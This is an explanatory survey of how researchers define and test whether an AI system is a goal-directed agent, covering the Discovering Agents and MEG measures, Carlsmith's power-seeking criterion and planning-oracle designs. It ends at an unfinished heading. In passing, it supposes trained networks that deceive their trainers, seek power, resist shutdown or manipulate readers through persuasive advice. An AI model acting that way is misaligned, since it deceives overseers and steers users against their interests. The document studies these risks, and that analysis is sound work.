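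One reader who had studied control systems welcomed the distinction between selection and control but doubted that it narrows down what a system will do, because a robot built one way can imitate a robot built another way. The reader found it more useful for noticing possibilities that someone thinking only about selection, or only about control, would miss. The possibility of imitation seriously limits the distinction's use in safety analysis, because knowing that engineers built a system as a controller doesn't rule out search inside it.

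Richard Ngo uses Demski's distinction in *On Goal-Models* (2026). He proposes describing an agent's goal as a model of how it wants the world to be, rather than as a utility function that scores every possible world. An architect who envisions a great cathedral works towards that one ideal and may be unable to say how much worse each alternative would be. Similarly, a rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be.

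Ngo thinks this description works best close to the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on a steady upward course, but a student who hopes to become one must first choose among career plans. This suggests that selection is the outer loop and control the inner one. But Ngo adds that the outermost loop may be control, because people choose plans that fit their self-image, such as "I'm a good person", and constantly adjust their lives to maintain it.

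A commenter objected that the student's choice is already control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. As a closer example of selection, the commenter described a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach, and takes the coach's favourite to a competition. The judges' taste may differ from the coach's, but that gap is much smaller than the one between a career plan and a career. The commenter therefore treats selection and control as ends of a scale of how large a gap a world model has to bridge. The objection is right about Demski's terms, but the student can still compare ten plans on paper before starting any, so the case resembles the chess program in having a search inside a controller.

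### Searching a map or the territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth classifies searches by where the things being compared or adjusted are located. A route planner works on roads in a model, so it searches a map. A thermostat works directly on the room, so he says it searches the territory.

His example is a pile of rocks and a reference weight. The task is to find the heaviest rock that isn't heavier than the reference. Suppose the reference weighs 5 kilograms and the rocks weigh 4.2, 5.3, 4.8 and 4.6.

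Someone searching the territory for the heaviest rock that is lighter than a reference rock can use a balance scale, which shows only which of two objects is heavier. The first rock is lighter than the reference, so the person keeps it. The second is heavier than the reference, so the person throws it away. The third is lighter than the reference but heavier than the first, so it replaces the first. The fourth is lighter than the third, so the person throws it away too. The person finds the right rock without learning what any rock weighs.

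To search a map, the person weighs each rock on a scale that shows kilograms and enters the weights in a spreadsheet. A program then makes the same comparisons in the same order and returns "rock 3". Someone still has to find rock 3, which may be hard if nobody labelled the rocks. Both versions use the same algorithm, but this one works on recorded weights instead of the rocks themselves.

The spreadsheet takes more work, but people can reuse it, for example to find the heaviest rock or the two that together weigh 9.5 kilograms. The person could also have made it before knowing that anyone would ask. Wentworth calls a map a capital investment. Drawing a street map to find one short route would be wasteful, but thousands of drivers can use the same map for different trips. A map can also be arranged to make it easier to use. One commenter pointed out that if the rocks are already sorted by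 weight, each new reference takes far fewer comparisons, about ten for 1,000 rocks. Another commenter noted that a map helps only with questions about what its maker recorded, so a list of weights wouldn't help someone who wants the most beautiful rock.

Maps also introduce errors. The scale may drift, the numbers may be too coarse, someone may mistype an entry, or the person may pick up the wrong rock at the end. So we should expect a map search to fail by exploiting errors in its model. The territory search avoids those errors because it needs only a working balance. For the same reason, many feedback controllers work well even when engineers' models of the system are slightly wrong. But a territory search makes its mistakes in the world. This does little harm if a thermostat overheats a room for five minutes, but it would be dangerous to look for the safe dose of a new drug that way.

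The two distinctions don't always agree. Demski classes evolution as selection, but it tests real organisms and so searches the territory. Sorting rocks with a balance also looks like selection, because the rocks don't change and only the last one matters. Wentworth claims only that his distinction is *usually* the right way to understand Demski's clusters. His main reason is that possibilities that never happened exist only in a model. Even evolution samples only a tiny part of the space of DNA sequences, and it is people who describe the rest as options.

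Several commenters doubted that there are two kinds of search. One argued that a spreadsheet is also a physical object, so the only difference is where the information is stored. Another argued that the difference is one of degree, since both methods convert information from one form to another and the spreadsheet just adds more conversions. Cases that mix the two methods support these doubts. For example, a missile might follow GPS to the right area and then use its sensors to find the target. Someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park keeps checking both a phone map and the view ahead, and arguably the brain combines them into a single map.

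These objections show that the boundary isn't sharp, but the practical difference remains. Stored information can be used for a new task or go out of date, but a fresh measurement can't do either until somebody records it.

### When does a system need a map?

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", every good regulator would contain a representation of the system it regulates.

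Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper's title is badly misleading. The theorem shows that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness behaves *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its response, but it need not do this internally. A regulator that just copied its input to its output could count as a "model" under the original definition.

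He then gives conditions under which a regulator does have to keep a model. For example, a warehouse robot might look over the shelves in the morning and receive an order in the afternoon. It must respond to the order as well as possible, it can't go back and look again, and its memory is so limited that it stores as little as it can. If every order is for batteries, it only needs to remember where the batteries are, but if the order could be for anything, it has to remember where everything is likely to be.

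Let *X* be what the robot sees in the morning, *S* the state of the warehouse and *M* what the robot stores. Wentworth proves that for any two possible morning views *x* and *x*′,

*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′) exactly when *P*(*S* | *x*) = *P*(*S* | *x*′)

The robot stores the same thing after two views exactly when both views support the same beliefs about the warehouse. Storing different things in that case would waste memory. Assuming the possible orders are varied enough, two views that support different beliefs will require different responses to some order, so storing the same thing after both would sometimes lead to a worse response.

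*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or pursues more complex goals.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers simpler systems by changing what "having a model" means. In the paper's example, a thermostat is a good regulator if the room stays between, say, 19 and 25 degrees indefinitely from at least one set of starting conditions. An observer can then always describe the thermostat as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates from its sensor. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on how the observer chooses to describe the system.

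If a system copes with many new goals, engineers have good reason to expect it to contain a substantial world model. But they can't conclude that the system searches that model. It might apply a formula to the model instead, as a guided missile can.

### Working out an answer or learning it in advance

Beren Millidge drew a third distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimization works out an answer from scratch for each problem, as a chess program does when it builds a new search tree for each move. Amortised optimization learns from many problems and their solutions, then maps a new problem straight to an answer, as a chess network does when it picks a move without explicit search.

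Let *x* be a problem, *y* an answer and *L* a measure of how bad the answer is. Adapting a commenter's restatement of Millidge's equations, the two methods are:

- Direct: *g*(*x*) = the *y* that minimises *L*(*x*, *y*)
- Amortised: *g*(*x*) = *f*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*), where training has already chosen the numbers φ so that *f*<sub>φ</sub> gives good answers on average across the training examples

"Amortised" means that the initial computing is spread over many later uses. Suppose a direct route planner takes 10 seconds per request. Producing a million solved examples with it would take about 116 days of computing. If a network trained on those examples then answers in a hundredth of a second, it saves almost 10 seconds per request, so it recovers the time spent producing the examples after about a million requests.

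Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo used learned estimates to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so its search had far fewer branches to examine. Millidge thinks people combine them too, acting automatically in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important. A commenter described how a chatbot's developers could use one scoring program in either way. They could generate a hundred answers to each question and show the one with the highest score, or use the scores in training so that the first answer is usually good.

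Millidge expects the two methods to fail differently. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find an answer unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends heavily on its objective. An amortised optimizer tends to stay close to its training examples. Its main danger is misgeneralisation, where the learned mapping gives bad answers in unfamiliar conditions, so its designers must consider the examples as well as the objective. Because these systems tend to stay close to their examples, he also doubts that anyone could solve AI alignment by asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A better predictor of today's text would better imitate what people today imagine such a book would contain.

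Commenters thought this made amortised systems sound too safe. If the examples include harmful solutions, the network will learn those too. A network might also learn to do direct optimization internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a reason to expect this in varied environments, where a system that searches can adapt to a new situation immediately, whereas training can only correct a policy afterwards. Millidge acknowledged the possibility in a postscript. He thought the networks of 2022 had too few steps between input and output for powerful search, but that a language model might spread a search over many steps by writing text and reading it back. One commenter replied that nobody knows what kind of network direct optimization requires.

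In *Optimisation* (2026), Raymond Douglas makes a similar comparison between behaviour guided by predictions and behaviour shaped by selection. A hacker who meets a new defence predicts what might get past it. Bacteria that have evolved resistance to one antibiotic can't do this when they meet another. Douglas warns that people who mistake selected behaviour for predictive behaviour will expect it to generalise better than it does and will see intentions that aren't there. His terms can mislead readers of Demski, because Douglas calls tree search "predictive" while Demski calls it "selection".

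### Searchers and controllers produced by training

In 2020, Demski applied his own distinction to trained networks, using "mesa-searcher" for a network that has learned to search and "mesa-controller" for one that has learned to steer towards something without searching. He was reacting to reports of networks that go on learning after training has stopped. Researchers had trained an agent on many bandit problems with different odds, then frozen the numbers that training adjusts. On a new bandit, the agent still tried the options and settled on the one that gave the most reward, so it must have kept track of the rewards in its temporary internal activity.

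This doesn't require search. One reader suggested that the agent might, 90% of the time, choose whichever option had the highest payouts over the last ten tries, and otherwise choose at random. Rohin Shah thought the result unsurprising, because any good policy depends on what the agent observes. An agent playing a bandit looks at the payouts, just as one playing Pong looks at the ball before moving. Demski agreed that there is a continuum between carrying out a learned task and learning a new one, and accepted that the experiment was only slight evidence that the agent was learning a new task.

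A mesa-searcher could plan to deceive the people training it, while a mesa-controller made of simple rules would have no plan. But Demski worried that a network that learns a learning algorithm might, with or without search, adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody saw in training. He concluded that researchers might find a way to prevent mesa-searchers and still face a serious problem from mesa-controllers.

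## What tests tell an agent from other systems?

Demski's mesa-controllers show that a network might pursue something harmful without doing any search, so a test for agents can't just look for search. One alternative is to ask whether a system behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. According to coherence arguments from decision theory, anyone who doesn't behave this way is using a strategy that some other strategy would sometimes beat and never lose to. For example, suppose someone will pay £1 to swap an apple for a banana, £1 to swap the banana for a cherry, and £1 to swap the cherry for an apple. After three swaps they have an apple again and £3 less. Some people concluded that advanced AI would avoid such losses, and would therefore act like a utility maximiser and pursue goals.

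In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah rejects the last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever a system has done, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. The fruit swapper may simply enjoy swapping. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to its own sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. A stone's behaviour also maximises some utility function, so fitting one can't be what makes something an agent.

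Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that since not all behaviour is dangerous, a concept that fits all behaviour can't by itself imply danger. She nevertheless disagrees with Shah, because she thinks coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Even if she is right about how systems tend to change, we still can't tell from that whether a particular system is an agent now.

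Shah accepted in a later discussion that the claim isn't empty if we also know what a system would have done in situations that never arose. A record of past behaviour doesn't include that information, so a useful test has to get it from experiments or add some other requirement.

### The intentional stance

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in treating a system as an agent with goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. He described three ways to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. In the design stance, we use what the system was built to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would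 satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, turn on the heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a Go-playing network, the intentional stance is clearly better, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The network could be AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well even without tree search, so an agent in this sense need not search.

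The stance also avoids an old argument about whether machines have mental states. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the lack of an agreed definition back to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one that includes knowledge, belief and intention. An observer who takes Dennett's stance can describe a machine in the stronger terms without first proving that it has beliefs.

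*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that tests built on the intentional stance don't identify the mechanism that causes an action, and that their results may depend on how much agency the observer assumes. The first objection matters most when someone needs to predict how a system will behave in new conditions, where a description that has worked so far may stop working.

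### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. Let *x* be the inputs and *y* the outputs that an observer has recorded. The probability of the outputs under each kind of explanation is a weighted average over many hypotheses:

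- Devices: *M<sub>d</sub>* = Σ *w<sub>d</sub>* *P*(*y* | *x*, device *d*)
- Agents: *M<sub>g</sub>* = Σ *w<sub>u</sub>* *P*(*y* | *x*, agent with goal *u*)

The weights *w* state how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent hypotheses together and about 1 in 77 million under the device hypotheses, so the probability that it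 was an agent was about 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. The result favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

The method addresses Shah's objection by giving little weight to tailor-made goals. In the general version, a goal's weight can halve with each extra bit in its description, so a utility function that just lists a robot's twitches gets a tiny weight. The grid experiment excluded such functions.

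However, the answer depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep a single goal, a device explained the path better. When Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally switch goals, an agent explained it far better. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps got a 92% probability of being a device, but this only means that the device explanation did better than the agent one, as neither predicted the path well.

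The general version has a further difficulty if the devices include every possible program, because one of them is a program that reads a goal and works out how to pursue it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device using a fixed number of extra bits, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device programs for their computing time. But agents' planning would not be penalised, so this could make everything look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on the length of the goal to correct for it. The classification of close cases could depend on these adjustments.

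### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Another weakness is that a test based only on what a system actually does may classify a rock as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

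To make this precise, *Discovering Agents* uses causal influence diagrams, which show cause and effect using three kinds of node. It calls them game graphs because they can include several agents. A decision node, drawn as a square, is something an agent chooses. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is what the agent is trying to achieve. A chance node, drawn as a circle, is any other relevant variable. Solid arrows show direct causal influence, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Researchers had already used such diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, but they usually assumed which nodes were decisions.

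In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and moves left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The diagram is

direction chosen → position → cheese

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. Suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse now gets the cheese only 30% of the time if it chooses right, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to left.

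The test looks for such switches. Each node has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines how the node depends on its causes. The ice's slipperiness is part of the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. Write *m<sub>D</sub>* for the policy behind a possible decision *D*, and do(*w*) for an experiment that sets the mechanism of another node *W* to *w* while holding the remaining mechanisms fixed. The policy responds to *W* if, for some pair of settings,

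*P*(*m<sub>D</sub>* | do(*w*)) ≠ *P*(*m<sub>D</sub>* | do(*w*′))

*D* counts as a decision and *W* as its utility if the response also passes two checks:

- It continues when experimenters cut off everything that *W* affects. This shows that the system values *W* for its own sake. The mouse's position fails this check, because the mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.
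- It disappears when experimenters cut off everything that *D* affects. This shows that the system was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram if, among other assumptions, every agent responds optimally to each experiment and the experimenters can set the mechanisms however they like. No real system is likely to meet these assumptions exactly. The procedure also wrongly treats a person and a robot as a single agent when they share one utility.

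A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would keep switching on when the room is cold even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a policy frozen after training generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple systems often get their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A frozen network may still pass if it learned how to adapt. The bandit-playing network that Demski discussed would probably pass, because it switches to whichever option starts to give higher rewards.

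### The test on two route planners

Whether a planner passes can depend on its scoring rule. Suppose two route planners each display one line of text naming a route. Planner A uses an if-followed score, the time the route would take if someone drove it. Planner B uses an if-shown score, the time the driver actually takes to arrive after seeing the display. A company updates both planners weekly with the latest information about roads and drivers.

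The back streets take 24 minutes and the main road takes 30. Drivers who ignore the display take their usual route, which is 40 minutes. At first everyone follows the display, so both planners show the back streets. The company then tries three changes:

| Condition | Planner A shows | Planner B shows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the display | Back streets | Back streets |
| 60% of drivers refuse to take the back streets | Back streets | Main road |
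| Nobody looks at the display | Back streets | Back streets, because all routes tie and it uses alphabetical order |
| Nobody looks, and roadworks raise the back streets to 35 minutes | Main road | Back streets, still by alphabetical order |

In the second row, showing the back streets would make the average trip 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 40 = 33.6 minutes, so Planner B does better by showing the main road. Planner A's choice doesn't change, because its score doesn't depend on whether drivers obey.

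The last two rows show the test of cutting off a decision's effects. When nobody is looking, the display can't affect anyone's journey. Planner B then no longer has any reason to respond to roadworks, but Planner A responds anyway. In a diagram that contains the display, the driver's behaviour and the arrival time, Planner B's display is therefore a decision aimed at early arrival, while Planner A's is not. Someone who reads the same line of text from both planners in an ordinary week couldn't tell them apart.

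Planner A can still count as an agent if the analyst adds a node to the diagram for the score it computes. Planner A changes its route whenever the scoring rule changes, and would stop adapting if its choice no longer affected the score. So it pursues a high score inside its own computer, whereas Planner B also adapts to how people react. This difference would matter if the company let both planners write persuasive advice, because persuading people would serve only Planner B's objective.

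Kenton and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a published proposal for safer recommender systems. To remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions, the proposal scores recommendations by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than by actual clicks. Whether this works depends on where the model came from. If a company trained it on records of how people clicked after seeing recommendations, a change in how recommendations affect opinions would change the model's predictions and, through them, the system's policy. Adding the mechanisms to the original diagram, which looks the same in either case, shows the difference.

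### How much does a goal help with prediction?

The tests described so far sort systems into agents and non-agents, although the first attaches a probability to the result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance someone can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

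A system may pursue a goal clumsily, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. ("Maximum entropy" means as random as possible.) For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, such a policy has the form

ρ(*d* | *s*) = e<sup>β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]</sup> / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> e<sup>β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]</sup>

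Here E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the decision, and β represents skill. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of an actual policy π towards a utility function *U* is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>ρ</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log ρ(*D* | Pa<sub>*D*</sub>) − log(1/*n<sub>D</sub>*) ) ]

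In this formula, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available to the system at decision *D*, and *n<sub>D</sub>* is the number of options it has. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would predict it.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can see it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also predicts 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves.

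A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they suggest a version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

They answer Shah's objection by restricting what the goal can be about. If a utility function can rank a system's own actions, every policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, just as the twitching robot does. The analyst should instead define the goal over outcomes such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A system that can't affect those outcomes always scores zero. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. Later attempts to score language models use other outcomes.

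The researchers tried MEG in a grid world with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As the share of random moves in a good policy rose from 10% to 50%, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to 0.2. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the target area. An optimal policy scored 37.8 with one target square but only 17 to 21 with two, three or four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. When the researchers used a neural network to find the goal that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described it better than the intended one.

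MEG has some advantages over Kenton and colleagues' test in *Discovering Agents*. It measures the degree of goal-directedness, and it doesn't require an analyst to label some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that the *Discovering Agents* test can give different verdicts on two diagrams of essentially the same mouse, depending only on whether the diagram includes those labels.

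But MEG measures behaviour only in the conditions the system meets, so using it can lead to the same mistake about the rock. If the rock's size counts as a choice among ten sizes, and only that size blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of log 10, or 2.3. In an ordinary week, the two route planners would get the same score for early arrival, because they choose the same routes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the conditions might help distinguish real goals from accidental ones. They also warn that a system's score may be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out the outcome it really pursues.

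### A criterion built for analysing risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that instrumental convergence would lead some AI systems to seek power. The argument applies only to systems that can work out how power would help them, so he defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

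The system only has to do something close enough to these steps that someone can predict its behaviour by assuming it performs them literally. Carlsmith thus adopts a version of Dennett's standard, but he requires the description used for prediction to include plans and a world model, so "it keeps the room warm" isn't enough. He doesn't require goals that last beyond a single task, or the explicit objective function that Hubinger and colleagues required. He also allows that a system made of many parts could plan even if none of the parts does.

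A system that can only answer questions may still be an agent. A system that generates plans is an agent only if it does so to choose outputs that promote its objectives. For example, a language model that continues the words "the following is an excellent business plan" may only be predicting text. By this standard, Planner B seems to be an agent, because it chooses what to display based on what will happen afterwards. Planner A probably isn't, since it would show the same route even if nobody were there to see it.

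Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars as agentic planners, but not thermostats, bottle caps or forest fires. He left AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, undecided because it wasn't clear whether it represented the long-term consequences of its moves. Applying all four approaches to some simple systems shows how much they differ:

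| System | Agents and devices | *Discovering Agents* | MEG | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | Possibly an agent | Not an agent | High, if its size counts as a decision | Not a planner |
| Thermostat | Borderline | An agent only together with its designers | High for room temperature | Not a planner |
| Trained Go network without tree search | Agent | Generally an agent only together with its training | High for winning | Unclear |

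Agentic planning alone isn't enough for the danger Carlsmith has in mind. AlphaGo plans only over board positions, so it can't consider what would happen if it had more computers. He therefore adds "strategic awareness", meaning the system plans with models good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people and the world. He also adds advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research.

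His criterion is the most closely tied to a particular failure but the hardest to check. He doesn't assume it's easy to tell whether a system plans in this way, and he offers no experiment. He also lists confusion about such concepts among the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead. An analyst could use the test in *Discovering Agents* to collect evidence about whether a system adapts to the effects of its actions, and then consider whether its world model includes power. Passing the test wouldn't show that the system plans, though, because a simple rule can also adapt.

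### Does every verdict depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure agency without first making choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They call these choices a reference frame. They start from a common definition with four conditions and argue that each depends on the frame:

- **A boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but a person using a stick could reasonably count as an agent with or without the stick.
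- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which causes the analyst includes.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that. Some further principle has to rule out trivial goals.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that gives a fixed response to each input adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the policy itself counts.

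Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that the procedure's answer depends on which variables the analyst includes, using a thermometer as an example. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the analyst's diagram includes all three, the procedure identifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If the diagram omits the blueprint, the procedure identifies the thermometer as the decision. If it omits only the readings, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is to produce a particular thermometer. Each answer is reasonable for the question that its diagram represents.

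Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's idea might help, by favouring the frames that predict or explain most. Their four examples are still convincing, and the tests above support them. Orseau and colleagues' triangle changed from a device to an agent when they allowed it to switch goals, and Planner A's status changed when the analyst added its score to the diagram.

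Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the question being asked, but the category can still be useful. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger sitting on a train is stationary relative to the seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Police can still enforce a speed limit because everyone knows that it refers to speed relative to the road. Similarly, once an engineer has specified the display, the driver's behaviour and the arrival time, an experiment can test whether Planner B adapts to drivers. Another engineer who runs the same experiment should get the same result.

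The safety concern often suggests which frame to use. If people worry that a system will manipulate them, the diagram has to include their beliefs and choices. If they worry that it will resist shutdown, the diagram has to include the off switch. An analyst could still choose a frame in which the system looks harmless, perhaps without realising it. An engineer who tested Planner B only by closing roads would learn that it finds good routes and might conclude that it is just a map program. The claim that a system is not an agent is therefore too vague to be reassuring unless the analyst also states where the system's boundary lies, which outcomes and goals they considered, and what changes the system faced in testing.

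## Can a system plan or predict well without goals of its own?

Designers could try to build a system that lacks some of what an agent needs, instead of testing whether a finished system is an agent. One way to divide agency is into four parts. A person making a cup of tea uses all four: a goal (drinking tea), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is), planning capacity (working out that they should go downstairs and switch it on) and implementation capacity (hands and legs). These parts may be hard to separate inside one human brain, but people often rely on somebody else for some of them.

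| Arrangement | The user supplies | The other party supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness, implementation | Planning | A coach, or a chatbot that gives advice |
| Planning oracle | Goals, implementation | Planning, awareness | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment to take at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals, awareness of the wider situation | Planning, implementation, local awareness | An employee who builds a website to a brief |
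| Representative | Goals | Everything else | The executor of a will |

The user does not have to be a full agent either. For example, a company has a legal purpose but no mind. Its board finds out what is going on and decides what would serve that purpose.

A planning advisor or planning oracle could in principle supply plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own. We can think of the ability to plan as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action. Google Maps does this for journeys. People can also plan for goals they don't share. For example, a homeowner might work out how a burglar would get in and buy better locks.

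These examples support the conceptual claim that a planner doesn't have to want the result of its plan. They don't show whether anyone can build a powerful, general planner without goals, since the homeowner has plenty of goals and only sets them aside for a moment. Supporters of the division accept that developers might give a strong planner goals by accident, or hide some in it deliberately, and that these would distort its plans as a conflict of interest distorts a consultant's advice. They worry less about other biases. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law gives slanted advice, but a bias like that is unlikely to lead a planner to seek power.

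Developers could easily build an if-shown score by accident. For example, they might train a medical system on which of its recommendations led to good results for patients. The system would look like a planning oracle, but its score would depend partly on whether patients took its advice.

The components also depend on one another. What someone needs to find out about a house depends on whether they want to buy it or burgle it, so a component that gathers information can't ignore goals entirely. Passing all the relevant context between components also adds overhead that a single agent might avoid.

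### What if the parts don't come apart?

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* accepts that a powerful program might do only some of what an agent does, but doubts that designers can easily make such a program both safe and useful. It describes a standard agent as one that repeatedly observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of possible policies, chooses the policy with the best expected consequences, and carries it out.

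A planning oracle changes the fourth step. If *U* is utility and do(*π*) means outputting the plan *π*, an ordinary agent that outputs plans picks the one with the highest

E[*U* | do(*π*)]

while the oracle picks the one with the highest

E[*U* | do(*π*), people follow the plan]

The agent therefore scores a text by what would happen if it were shown to people, while the oracle scores it by what would happen if it were followed. Restricting an ordinary agent to text doesn't change how it scores its options. Its text becomes its action, and it chooses the words it expects to have the best results, treating its readers as part of the environment.

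Arbital also describes ways in which more careful designs might fail:

- A system that only estimates probabilities may still have to decide which calculation to do next. If it can't choose its own thoughts by their expected results, it may think too badly to be of any use. It would be safe in the way that a rock is safe.
- A system that imitates people may have to imitate their planning, and so bring back the dangers of planning.
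- A system that only learns whichever policies earn the highest reward may turn out to be a mesa-optimizer, with planning that its designers can't easily see.

These failures are hypothetical, and Arbital gives no evidence of how likely they are. Both sides agree that a planner without goals is conceivable, but they disagree about whether people can build one that does important work.

Engineers could help to decide this by comparing two systems with the same computing budget, one divided into separate components and the other trained as a single agent, on long tasks such as developing a drug. If the divided system fell further behind as the tasks got harder, that would support Arbital's position. If it kept up, the engineers would still have to check that its planner lacked goals, perhaps by changing how readers respond to its plans and seeing whether the planner then writes different ones.

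Even if an AI that answers questions can keep up, that might not settle another question raised on Arbital, which is how it would protect anyone from a more agentic system built by somebody else. This question concerns AI worldwide, so a design can fail to provide that protection and still be safe for its own users.

### Proposers, critics and implementers

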